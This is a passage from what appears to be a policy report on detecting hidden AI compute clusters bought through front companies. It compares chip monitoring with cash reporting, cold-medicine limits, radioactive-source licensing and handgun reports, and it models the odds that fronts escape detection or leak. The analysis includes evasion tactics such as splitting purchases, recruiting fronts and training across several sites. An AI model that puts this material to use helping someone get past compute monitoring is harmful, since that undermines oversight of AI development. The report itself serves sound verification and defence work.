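| Reseller | The customer, delivery address and payment | Other resellers' sales to the same customer |
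| Bank | The payer, the recipient and the amount | The number and type of chips |
| Customs | The parties, quantity and destination of declared exports | Domestic sales and what happens after delivery |
| Data-centre operator | The equipment on site and who rents the space | How its customers obtained their equipment |
| Power company | Electricity use at each site | Which machines use the electricity |

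A bank may see that a company paid a server dealer $2 million without knowing whether the money bought 50 H100s or a large storage system. A reseller knows what it sold, but not what the same customer bought elsewhere. To count the chips a hidden buyer has acquired, a monitor needs both kinds of record, usually from several banks and sellers. Combined records can also reveal mismatches between payers and recipients, like the one in the ALX case.

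Research on money laundering gives some idea of how much a partial view weakens detection. In a simulation by Deprez and colleagues, a single bank saw on average 7 percent of the network around its customers and could not reliably detect anything. Pooling data from the 50 largest banks raised the visible share to 42 percent, and the method then worked about as well as it did with every transaction, though even that performance was modest.

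Two studies by the BIS Innovation Hub differ on how much sharing data helps detect money laundering. *Project Aurora* found that joint analysis could detect up to three times as much complex laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80 percent. Its simulated data covered 29 institutions in six countries, according to the Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. In Project Hertha, banks found 44 percent of illicit accounts alone and 49 percent with help from the payment system. The results may differ because Project Aurora compared sharing with the fixed rules that banks use today, while the banks in Project Hertha already had modern software. Some of Project Aurora's improvement probably came from better analysis rather than more data.

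A chip seller has less data to work with than the banks in Project Hertha, which could see all their customers' payments. For chips, getting the data therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than analyzing it, although having the data would not guarantee detection. Sellers might be willing to compare customers through coded lists like those that Tian and colleagues used. But that method assumes that both institutions identify an account in the same way, so sellers would first need a common customer number or a reliable way to match their records.

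Exporters must already file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all read the filings. Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically BIS reviews shipping documents, and they describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated. The filings also show total shipments rather than what a data centre holds now. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance under its Validated End User programme must keep them and report twice a year.

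The best place to start collecting records is probably near the top of the supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments should track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because few companies make and supply them. With records from manufacturers, server makers and the main distributors, a monitor could trace most new chips to the first reseller or customer. It would still need the resellers' records to identify many of the smaller buyers.

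### Why used chips leave the weakest trail

Each resale adds another business whose records a monitor has to obtain. The chip manufacturer knows a chip's serial number and the server maker knows who first bought the server, but neither is likely to learn that a dealer later bought 50 servers and sold them to 20 companies. A resale inside the United States produces no export filing. The serial number is still on the hardware, but a monitor can't use it to find the current owner unless someone recorded each sale.

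The original sellers also have little legal reason to track their products. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions if they see warning signs, but they will rarely see any in a sale between two strangers several years later. Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to trace every chip through all its owners, so they propose tracing a random sample, mainly to check direct sales by US companies.

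This gap matters most for small clusters. A treaty-size cluster needs only 37 used servers with eight H100s each, which a few dealers could supply from ordinary stock. A monitor that relied on sales records alone would probably miss them, though a bank might notice that the money came from one source, and an inspector who found the servers could read their serial numbers.

### How chips compare with cash

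There are far fewer chip sales than bank payments. If customers spent as much as they recently have on servers with AI chips and other graphics processors, but bought only servers at the price of a B200 server, one at a time, there would be about 550,000 to 690,000 sales a year. Cheaper servers would raise that number and bulk orders would lower it. By comparison, Project Hertha simulated 308 million transactions a year, still far fewer than in a real large economy.

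A new server with eight H100s costs at least 25 times the $10,000 that triggers a currency report, so a seller can justify spending several hours checking who the customer is. An investigator who suspects that separate purchases are linked can use serial numbers to check this against the hardware.

However, most chip dealers don't have to report transactions the way banks do. For ordinary sales within the United States, a monitor would have to ask each dealer for its records or wait for a law requiring regular reports.

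Sales abroad are even harder to link to one buyer. US export law still applies to the chips after a foreign company buys them, and the US government can fine or prosecute a foreign reseller that breaks it. But an investigator first has to see the reseller's books and perhaps visit its warehouse, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this is practical without a formal agreement with the foreign government.

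## How adding up small purchases has worked for other goods

US regulators have tried adding up small purchases of several other goods, with mixed results. Limits on how much one named person can buy are fairly easy to enforce, but groups have evaded them by having each member buy within the limit. A rule requiring independent approval for every buyer probably worked better, although researchers disagree about how much.

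Most of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The table covers cash, pseudoephedrine (a cold medicine also used to make methamphetamine), radioactive material and handguns.

| Goods | Threshold | Who pools the records | What auditors or agencies measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | More than $10,000 in a day at one bank | FinCEN | Reports filed and opened | About 20 million reports a year, most of them never opened |
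| Pseudoephedrine, with tracking | 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month per person | A database shared by 17 states in 2012 | Blocked sales and drug labs found | Hundreds of thousands of blocked sales, but more labs |
| Pseudoephedrine, prescription only | None; every buyer needs a prescription | State prescription databases, though Oregon had none until 2011 | Drug labs found | Probably fewer labs; the size of the effect is disputed |
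| Radioactive sources | Stricter checks begin at category 2 | The national regulator, for categories 1 and 2 only | Undercover purchases below the threshold | Two sellers supplied amounts that might together reach category 2 |
| Handguns | Two or more to one buyer within five business days | The federal firearms agency | Trafficking cases, not the reports' performance | Unknown |

### Cash reports

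The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs) in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that annual CTR filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Financial firms filed 20.5 million CTRs and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). If the threshold had kept pace with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and firms would have filed at least 90 percent fewer CTRs.

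FinCEN keeps all the reports in one database, which more than 300 law enforcement agencies can search directly. The agencies never open most of the reports. Financial firms filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and agencies opened 5.4 percent of these through FinCEN's website in that period. Some agencies also download the reports to their own systems. Counting both routes, agencies opened about 4 million of the decade's reports in 2023, or less than 3 percent. Neither figure gives the full share for the decade, because the first leaves out the agencies' own systems and the second covers only one year. Agencies also may not have acted on the reports they opened.

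Investigators mostly search the database for people they already suspect, so the low share is less of a failure than it sounds. In a GAO survey, about 91 percent of agencies called CTRs important to their investigations or prosecutions, and 67 percent used them at least occasionally to identify the need for a new investigation. However, about 64 percent said they could have worked just as efficiently from SARs. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service began about 35 cases a year from CTRs, at most one for every half a million reports. Few other agencies record such outcomes, so the total is unknown. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) called for better information on how effective federal efforts against money laundering are overall.

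Financial firms also recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring on suspicious activity reports each year from 2019 to 2023. Many officials told GAO that the currency transaction report threshold is useful partly because criminals who change their behaviour to avoid it become easier to notice. Some customers with nothing to hide probably avoid it too. Bank staff described people who split a large transaction because they were uncomfortable giving personal details. The 900,000 figure therefore counts suspicions rather than crimes, and it omits cases the banks missed, so it cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

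The Treasury added the aggregation rule in 1987 to deal with structuring, and banks still apply it in different ways. One large bank records who is making any cash transaction of $500 or more, so that it can add up that person's transactions for the day. Three other large banks do not collect these details for transactions below $10,000. A chip seller that keeps no record of small buyers cannot add up their purchases, so a chip rule would have to cover what sellers record below the threshold as well as what they report above it.

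Banks can also combine too many transactions in one report. One bank had dealt with currency transaction reports (CTRs) that named more than 750 parties, and investigators said large combined reports may group unrelated transactions and make the money harder to follow. Agencies opened 52 percent of the reports with more than 50 parties in 2023, compared with about 2 percent of all reports. GAO warns that this difference may exist only because a long list of names matches more searches.

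GAO used FinCEN's figures to calculate that each CTR costs banks about $3.40 on average, but several banks and credit unions put the cost at $10 to $81, largely because their staff review reports by hand. For the 20.9 million reports in 2023, these figures imply a total of $71 million to $1.7 billion. Banks may exempt some low-risk customers, but many large and regional banks find it cheaper to file another report than to justify an exemption. The American Bankers Association, which lobbies for the industry, wants simpler aggregation rules and a threshold of at least $30,000. About three-quarters of law enforcement agencies told GAO that a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime.

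There would be far fewer reports on chip sales than currency transaction reports (CTRs). Even if every AI server were sold separately, the upper estimate is 690,000 sales a year, which is about 3 percent of the number of CTRs and less than a fifth of the number that agencies opened in 2023. Analysts could therefore examine unusual sales as they came in, instead of waiting for a suspect's name to search for. But the benefit that officials see in criminals changing their behaviour would not automatically carry over to chip sales, because chip dealers have no duty to report suspicious orders.

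### Limits on cold medicine

A methamphetamine producer buying pseudoephedrine is in a similar position to a group building a hidden cluster. Both want more of a physical product than one customer can buy without attracting attention, and both can ask other people to buy it for them.

In 2006, Congress limited each customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month, however many purchases they make. Customers must show identification, and sellers must keep a log. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) measured the effect of this law and earlier state laws by the number of methamphetamine lab incidents, which include finds of dumped chemicals and equipment as well as working labs. Incidents reported by police fell from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, after the limits took effect, then rose to more than 15,000 in 2010.

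Paper logs were hard to use because police had to go from shop to shop to read them. By December 2012, 19 states had electronic systems that checked each sale against the customer's earlier purchases and blocked sales that would put the customer over the limit. Seventeen of these states shared one system, the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), so purchases in one state counted towards the limit in the others. The medicine's manufacturers paid for NPLEx. In 2011, it blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, or nearly three for every hundred that went through.

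NPLEx enforced individual limits well, but electronic tracking did not reduce the number of meth labs. GAO looked at the three states that had used tracking longest. Between 2007 and 2011, lab incidents rose from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma and from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee. Kentucky introduced tracking in 2008 and the other two in 2006.

The rise had two main causes. Producers had begun to use a simpler method that needs less pseudoephedrine, which would probably have led to more small labs under any purchase limit. They had also begun to recruit groups of people who each bought the permitted amount and handed it over, a practice known as smurfing. The Tennessee Comptroller (2013) reports that police blamed the increase from 2008 to 2010 on producers who paid others to buy for them. The incident figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

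In 2012, a routine traffic stop in Tennessee led police to a group of at least eight people who had bought more than 664 grams in nine months using over 70 false identities. The tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases. Better identity checks would have made the group easier to trace but might not have stopped it, because eight people buying in their own names could have obtained 648 grams over the same period without exceeding the federal monthly limit.

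A cap on chips per buyer would have the same weakness. If the cap were 16, 19 fronts could together buy enough chips for a treaty-size cluster, and even a perfect register of each buyer's total would show no violation.

Blocking a sale can also deprive investigators of a lead. Before NPLEx, Indiana and Tennessee used systems that recorded purchases and let police see who had exceeded the limit, which could be grounds for a search warrant. Officials there told GAO that NPLEx slowed investigations because it kept suspects within the limit, which made them harder to tell apart from other customers. A chip monitor trying to find a whole group of buyers may therefore learn more from an alert the buyers don't see than from a refused order, provided that someone can act on the alert before the chips disappear.

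The tracking records were most useful when police already had a suspect. One Tennessee task force set an alert for a person with known links to methamphetamine. When that person bought more pseudoephedrine, the task force received an email and found that the buyer had sold it to a producer in Mississippi. Other police forces checked the records only after finding a lab, to help build a case.

Oregon and Mississippi instead made pseudoephedrine available only on prescription, from July 2006 and July 2010 respectively. The rule does not limit the quantity, but a health professional has to agree to prescribe it. GAO estimated that the rate of lab incidents in Oregon fell by more than 90 percent after the change, controlling for other factors such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. In Mississippi, incidents fell by 66 percent from their peak to about 321 in 2011. Some communities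 in Missouri also adopted the rule. Incidents fell by nearly half in the south-eastern area that contained most of these communities, but rose by 7 percent across the state.

The Oregon estimate is open to doubt. GAO acknowledges that its result contradicts two 2012 studies, and thinks the difference probably comes from the models and the date of the data. Incidents also fell by 76 to 94 percent between 2005 and 2011 in the states around Oregon, none of which had a prescription rule. The 2011 figures for all states may be too low, because federal money for cleaning up labs ran out for much of that year and police had less reason to report labs.

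Sales data suggest the rule made pseudoephedrine harder to obtain. Mississippi customers bought about 749,000 packs in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, not counting over-the-counter sales at Walmart. Part of this 74 percent fall must have come from ordinary patients who went without or chose another medicine. Some buyers went to neighbouring states, where NPLEx recorded more than 172,000 purchases with Mississippi identification, and Arkansas and Alabama tightened their rules for out-of-state customers.

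Oregon had no statewide prescription database until 2011, so its rule cannot have worked by adding up purchases across pharmacies. If it worked, it was probably because each recruit had to convince someone outside the group that they had a medical reason to buy. For chips, the equivalent would be an independent check that each buyer has a use for them and somewhere to run them. The check would have to verify what buyers say, because fronts have obtained thousands of chips despite the export licence rules by giving false information about the final user.

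### Radioactive sources

Hospitals, factories and laboratories use radioactive material that could also be used in a "dirty bomb", which spreads contamination with ordinary explosives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and state regulators license the material's owners. International rules sort the material into five categories by quantity. Category 3 begins at the amount that could permanently injure someone who handled it, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times.

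The checks become much stricter at category 2. A national database tracks category 1 and 2 sources by serial number from manufacture to disposal, and sellers must confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator or through an official system. Buyers of category 3 sources also need a licence, but sellers do not have to confirm it with the regulator, and the database does not track these sources. Several category 3 purchases could therefore add up to a category 2 quantity without anyone seeing the total.

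The US Government Accountability Office has used undercover investigators to test whether someone could combine small purchases of radioactive material into a larger, more dangerous quantity. In 2016, the investigators applied for licences for three fictitious companies. Regulators rejected two of the applications, according to Exchange Monitor, but an official accepted the third without examining important details of the business. Using a fraudulent version of that licence, the investigators obtained commitments from sellers to supply category 3 quantities that would together add up to a category 2 quantity.

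For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators went further and paid two US sellers for a category 3 quantity each, again using fraudulent licences. Both sellers shipped the material, and the investigators sent it back by refusing delivery. GAO concluded that someone might be able to obtain a category 2 quantity by buying from more than one seller.

Another attempt failed because a foreign seller asked a state regulator about the licence, a check that US rules did not require. The regulator realised that the licence was fraudulent and told the FBI, which contacted GAO. Without the seller's enquiry, the purchase would have gone ahead, and nobody had to link it to another order to expose it.

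These tests prove that the gap existed, but they were too few to show how often a real buyer would succeed. GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities in its 2022 investigation, so that investigation offers no comparable evidence about the stricter checks.

The NRC agreed that sellers should have to verify category 3 licences, but declined to order it immediately. Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* reports that a spokesman called the existing measures appropriate to the risk and said sudden new requirements could disrupt medical, academic and industrial work. NRC staff drafted a rule and sent it to the commissioners in December 2022. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the commissioners split 2–2, and the NRC dropped the draft in March 2024. A 2009 proposal to add category 3 sources to the national database had also failed on a tied vote.

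One objection was cost. NRC staff estimated in 2017 that bringing category 3 sources and licences into the national systems would cost about $11 million, plus $1.7 million a year in running costs, and they judged that the risk did not justify the expense. That judgment depends partly on which harms are counted. The NRC bases its security rules on deaths and injuries from radiation, which even a large dirty bomb might not cause. GAO wants it to consider clean-up costs and economic losses too, which could reach billions of dollars for a category 3 quantity. Regulators could disagree about chips in a similar way, because a threshold that suits the risk from a Grok 4-size cluster would be far too high for someone worried about a treaty-size one.

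According to the NRC, GAO also recommended in 2019 that extra security be required wherever category 3 sources at one facility add up to category 2. Because this rule would count what a site holds, it would not depend on linking the purchases, and the same is true of the draft treaty's limit on chips. However, it would help only at sites the regulator knew about.

Chip sales are harder to screen than sales of category 3 sources in one way, because an ordinary buyer inside the United States does not need a licence that a seller could check. But a hidden cluster has to run for months and draws a lot of power, so a monitor has more time to find it after the sale and more signs to look for.

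### Reports of multiple handgun sales

US gun dealers must file a report when one customer buys two or more handguns at once or within five consecutive business days. The reports go to the National Tracing Center of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). They are meant to alert ATF to possible trafficking, including by straw purchasers, who act as fronts by buying guns for other people.

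There appears to be no published study of how many straw purchasers these reports catch. The available figures cover trafficking investigations regardless of what prompted them. The Justice Department says ATF analysed 9,708 closed investigations that began between 2017 and 2021, the first such analysis in more than 20 years. *Everytown Responds to ATF’s New Gun Trafficking Report*, a summary by the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety, says 7,779 of the cases involved the trafficking of nearly 230,000 guns, and that straw purchasers took part in 39.5 percent of cases.

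Straw purchasers handled a smaller share of the guns themselves. Everytown for Gun Safety (2026), in a comment on a rule ATF proposed in 2026, cites ATF data linking them to nearly 38,000 guns, an average of 11 per investigation. That is about a sixth of the total, if both sets of figures cover the same cases. As with smuggled chips, investigators may be more likely to find larger schemes.

The reporting rule adds up one customer's purchases over a few days, so it is much better at detecting a person who buys many guns quickly than a group that splits its purchases. ATF lists both individual buyers and "organized straw purchasing rings" as sources of trafficked guns, but the rule does not add one ring member's purchases to another's. A straw purchaser may also show genuine identification, in which case the dealer knows who is buying the gun but not who will end up with it.

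ATF also has limited staff to follow up reports. It has about 2,500 special agents for the whole country, according to the foreword to its trafficking study. The 9,708 closed investigations amount to fewer than one per agent per year, although agents have other duties and the figure excludes cases that were still open.

A similar report for chips would be more useful against the smugglers caught so far, most of whom bought through a single company, than against a group with many front companies. But a five-day window would be too short, because a company can wait weeks or months between server orders.

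### What separates success from failure

A rule that adds up purchases needs records pooled across sellers. Without them, two sellers of radioactive material had no way to learn that they were both supplying the same investigators. Pooling catches a customer who goes to many sellers, but the rise in drug labs under NPLEx shows that it isn't enough. Unless someone also looks for links between customers, it misses groups who buy for the same person.

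Verifying identity has a similar limit. A quick call to the regulator can expose a false licence, and a company register can show whether a chip buyer exists, but neither would reveal that a real company with real directors was buying for someone else. It matters more whether the person checking has the authority and knowledge to ask why this customer needs the goods. Doctors in Oregon had that authority and knowledge, but a chip dealer may lack them and also wants to make the sale.

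None of these rules reliably adds up a group's purchases. The cash rule comes closest, but it covers only links the bank already knows about. Someone monitoring chip purchases could do better by linking records and looking for the cluster built from the chips. There is much less to find with pseudoephedrine, because producers soon turn it into methamphetamine.

Someone also has to act on the alerts. The Tennessee task force caught a supplier because it had chosen a person to watch and investigated when the email alert arrived. Millions of cash reports sit in a database until someone searches for a name. A chip monitor would need investigators with the time to question buyers and visit sites, and the power to obtain records from sellers and banks.

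Any such system is hard to evaluate because the cases it detects don't show how many it missed. More alerts could mean better detection or more crime. The pseudoephedrine record is unusually informative because police counted drug labs separately from blocked sales, so GAO could see that the product was still getting through. Random inspections of data centres could provide a similar independent measure for chips.

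Another advantage of test purchases like those in the radioactive-source investigations is that the testers know how many attempts they made. A regulator would need many such tests, because a chip monitor that caught all 30 realistic test schemes could still be missing about one scheme in ten. The result would also apply only to schemes like the ones the testers had thought of.

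## Whether a scheme with many fronts would hold together

A hidden buyer with 19 fronts has a fair chance of keeping them all secret, but one with thousands will almost certainly have some discovered. Discovery of a few fronts ends the scheme only if investigators can trace them to the buyer in time. Even if they can't, the money for the chips has a common source, and the chips eventually need power, a network and staff, any of which can reveal the cluster.

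### The chance that every front stays hidden

Suppose that a hidden buyer uses *n* fronts and that investigators discover each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each front escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so:

Chance that every front escapes = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The next table applies this to four of the earlier estimates of how many fronts a cluster needs.

| Cluster and cap per buyer | Fronts | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
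|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-size, 16 chips | 19 | 98% | 83% | 38% |
| Grok 4-size, 1,700 chips | 86 | 92% | 42% | 1% |
| Grok 4-size, 758 chips | 193 | 82% | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| Grok 4-size, 16 chips | 9,100 | About 1 in 9,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Nobody has measured *p*. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of 25 percent, but that is a share of smuggled computing power, not of buyers, so it can't be used as *p*. If *p* were 25 percent, even 19 fronts would have less than a 1 percent chance of all escaping detection.

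The formula also rests on assumptions that may be wrong, including that each front is found or missed independently of the others. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that nobody looks closely at chip sales, and a 10 percent chance of a campaign that finds each front with probability 10 percent. The average *p* is still 1 percent, but the chance that all 193 fronts escape rises from 14 percent to 90 percent. If the campaign happens, it finds about 19 of them. A monitor that wants to catch at least one front in every scheme therefore does better with steady checks than with occasional campaigns.

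Another assumption is that one discovery ends the scheme. At a *p* of 1 percent, a buyer with 9,100 fronts would expect to lose about 91 of them and 1 percent of the chips, which would hardly affect the cluster. The buyer's risk depends on whether investigators can trace a front back to the buyer. If they could do so in only one of every hundred discoveries, the buyer would have a 40 percent chance of escaping, even with 9,100 fronts. This could reverse the table's result for very large schemes.

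Investigators can compare the fronts they discover, so treating each discovery as a separate attempt to trace the buyer probably understates the chance of finding them. Two discovered fronts give an analyst one pair to compare, while 91 give 4,095. A payer or warehouse that appears in a dozen files is much easier to notice than one that appears in two, if the same people can see all the files.

The result could also reverse if small orders attract far less attention than large ones. For 9,100 buyers of 16 chips to be as safe as 193 buyers of 758 chips, each small buyer would have to be about 47 times less likely to be caught. That is roughly the ratio of the order sizes, so splitting would make little difference if the risk were proportional to size. Every front carries some risk however small its order, but a seller may not check very small orders at all. A monitor can limit that advantage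 by checking a random sample of them.

Finally, investigators may be too slow. The Commerce Department's systems flagged Megaspeed in 2024, and prosecutors had announced no charges by late 2026. If half of all discoveries came too late to matter, the 193 fronts would have a 38 percent chance of success at a *p* of 1 percent.

Delay is especially harmful if the aim is to prevent a dangerous model from existing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that it may be impossible to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Seizing the chips after training would prevent further use of that cluster, but the model could already be elsewhere.

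### How long people keep secrets

Fronts can also fail from the inside. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long a group can keep a secret before one of its members reveals it. David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to test claims such as the faked Moon landing, but his formula can be applied to any group of constant size:

Chance of exposure within *t* years = 1 − e<sup>−*t* × (1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>)</sup>

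If *N* people know the secret and each has a chance *r* of leaking it in a given year, deliberately or by accident, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Grimes assumes a single leak is enough to expose the group, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders.

He estimated *r* from three secrets that eventually came out, assuming that each had by then reached at least an even chance of exposure:

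- PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), lasted about six years. Counting all 30,000 NSA staff gives a leak rate of about 4 per million people per year.
- In the Tuskegee study, US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Counting 6,700 people over 25 years gives almost the same rate.
- The FBI's crime laboratory used unsound forensic methods for at least six years after a scientist there began to object. With 500 people, the rate is about 245 per million, or 60 times the PRISM rate.

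Grimes used the lowest rate for his main results, to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent risk of exposure, and about 1,250 could keep one for ten years.

The next table applies his formula to chip fronts. It assumes that one person in each front knows about the scheme and that the group needs two years to buy the chips and train a model.

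| People who know | Chance of a leak at the PRISM rate | Chance of a leak at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| 193 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 9,100 | 7% | 83% |

Grimes's paper is best known for its argument that large conspiracies fail, but that conclusion depends on their having to last many years, and a hidden cluster may need to last only two. On these figures, leaks would seriously threaten a scheme with 9,100 fronts only at the higher rate, and a monitor could not count on leaks to expose a scheme with 193.

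In *Correction* (March 2016), Grimes acknowledged that his original equation was wrong for groups that change in size, as a buying scheme would while it recruited fronts. The corrected version adds up the changing risk over time. His conclusions for groups of constant size did not change.

Another flaw affects very large groups. The formula treats the yearly chance of at least one leak as the expected number of leaks, but a probability cannot exceed 1, however many people know the secret, so the answer depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used a weekly rate and found that a secret shared by about 887,000 drug company employees would have a 95 percent chance of exposure within 45 weeks. With a yearly rate, the same formula gives about three years. Switching to weeks raises the 83 percent in the table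 to 99 percent but barely changes the other figures.

The data behind Grimes's estimate are a bigger worry. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked at only three cases, that they have little in common, and that all of them came to light. Nobody knows how many conspiracies have stayed secret, so the sample may overstate how often people leak. Counting whole staffs as people who knew the secret has the opposite effect. If only 300 NSA employees had known about PRISM, for example, its leak rate would be 100 times higher, and above the FBI rate. Grimes recognises both problems and thinks that most conspiracies leak faster than his estimate, but three cases are too few to show whether he is right.

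A leak also doesn't always expose a secret. The FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal became public. A chip monitor would need people to follow up tips as well as a way to receive them.

Hagen also discusses an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed Grimes's three cases were not conspirators. They worked for the institutions involved and found out what their colleagues were doing. In a chip scheme, an accountant, a landlord or a warehouse worker might do the same, so more people may be able to expose the scheme than agreed to keep it secret. There could also be fewer people who know about the scheme than there are fronts, because, as Dentith notes, people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. A director who believes that the chips are for an ordinary client can't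 leak the secret, but would have no reason to lie to an investigator.

There is least reason to expect leaks from small groups. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, argues that "someone would have talked" is not enough to rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to add members. He adds that investigations often take a long time and that conspirators have good reasons to keep quiet. All of these points apply to the 19 fronts behind a treaty-size cluster.

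### Where separate purchases come together

If no two fronts shared an owner, director, address, bank or seller, sales records alone would give a monitor almost nothing to link them. But the fronts' money would still come from somewhere, and their chips would have to become one cluster. A monitor could therefore still link them through funding, shipping, the building, the network and the staff. Separate buying makes the first two harder to see but does little to hide the other three.

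Funding for a large cluster is hard to hide because few people or organisations can supply the billions of dollars that a Grok 4-size cluster costs. Many companies could afford a treaty-size one, however. Financial investigators also depend on formal records, which Barnett warns smuggled chips may not have.

A monitor has a brief opportunity to detect the scheme while the chips are moving from the fronts to wherever they will run. But each carrier knows only its own deliveries, and shipments within the United States leave no customs record.

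A building that houses a large cluster is much easier to notice than one that houses a small cluster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a treaty-size cluster would draw about 0.35 megawatts and a Grok 4-size cluster about 175 megawatts. They cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a monitor could plausibly examine every site large enough for a Grok 4-size cluster. The monitor could not identify a treaty-size cluster by power use alone, because many ordinary buildings and server rooms use as much.

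Power use will also become a weaker clue because chips each year perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before, according to figures cited by Scher and Thiergart. After two years of such progress, a cluster with the same computing capacity as the Grok 4-size one would need about 68 megawatts. Liquid cooling, which some newer chips require, might help identify an AI site, but they think a government could conceal the difference.

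Purchases of networking equipment are a less studied clue. Two servers need little equipment to connect them, but a cluster of thousands needs many fast switches and cables. A large order for these from a company with no known cluster would be worth asking about, even if the seller had never sold that company a chip. The clue would be weak for a treaty-size cluster of a few dozen servers, which needs no more networking equipment than many ordinary businesses buy.

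Staff may be the most useful link between the fronts for investigators, because an engineer who works on the cluster knows that it exists and probably where it is, while the director of a front may know neither. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so others might notice if several of them disappeared from public work. A group that only wanted to copy a known method could draw on more people.

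Scher proposes rewarding and protecting people who report a secret project. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests interviewing researchers, and running sting operations to find people willing to work on a banned project or rent chips to one. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are relatively simple to set up but might not work, because much depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

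### If the chips never share a building

The strongest objection to the argument from convergence points is that distributed training could remove the need for a single building. Scher and Thiergart expect a determined government to accept the drawbacks. The money and staff would still have a common source, and the sites would have to exchange data. More sites would also need more power connections and involve more landlords and technicians, any of whom might notice something. But a monitor that looked only for very large buildings would miss a cluster spread across smaller sites.

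Barnett describes several possible responses:

- Governments could limit the total memory of any cluster that they do not monitor.
- They could lower the number of chips that an unmonitored cluster may contain. This would bring more owners under inspection and make the system more intrusive.
- Internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that suggest joint training, though a skilled group might disguise them.
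- Intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly.

Barnett and Scher both also consider restricting research into distributed training. Such restrictions would work only if they took effect before the methods became good enough.

Scher and Thiergart propose another safeguard for sites that inspectors already know about. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a small group of chips, such as 128, but sharply limit the data that could enter or leave the group. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little outside communication, but linking them with other groups for a larger training run would be inefficient. This appears feasible with modest changes to existing equipment. It would not help with an undeclared site, because inspectors would not be there to install or check the limit.

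Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips partly because some sites may go undeclared. Fewer than 20 plants make the advanced chips, and Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A monitor could therefore account for most of it without visiting every small owner. But even if a monitor accounted for 99 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 200,000 would still be missing, more than enough for a Grok 4-size cluster.

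### What a state, a company and a criminal group can hide

A state can hide the most because it can pay from a secret budget, supply its own power and put the chips in a military site that foreign inspectors may not enter. Scher and Thiergart think it could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of computing capacity, with some difficulty. It can also punish people who talk, and its security services already employ staff trained to keep secrets, so Grimes's higher leak rate may be a poor estimate for such a project.

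A state would need fronts mainly to buy chips abroad, where it cannot control the sellers, banks or investigators. It may not need them at home, where it controls the companies that own the chips. It would also have to hide from rival intelligence agencies. Scher suggests international inspections at short notice, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries cannot refuse but none has yet requested.

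A large legitimate company has little reason to buy through fronts, because it can order thousands of chips openly and already has the buildings, network and engineers to use them. It can still hide what it uses the chips for. A monitor would learn almost nothing new by linking the company's purchases, so inspectors would have to check the work itself. The company also has published accounts, outside auditors and many employees who never agreed to break the law. Scher proposes placing permanent inspectors inside such companies, as the United States does at every nuclear power plant, and asking staff in different divisions to confirm that the company is doing no banned work.

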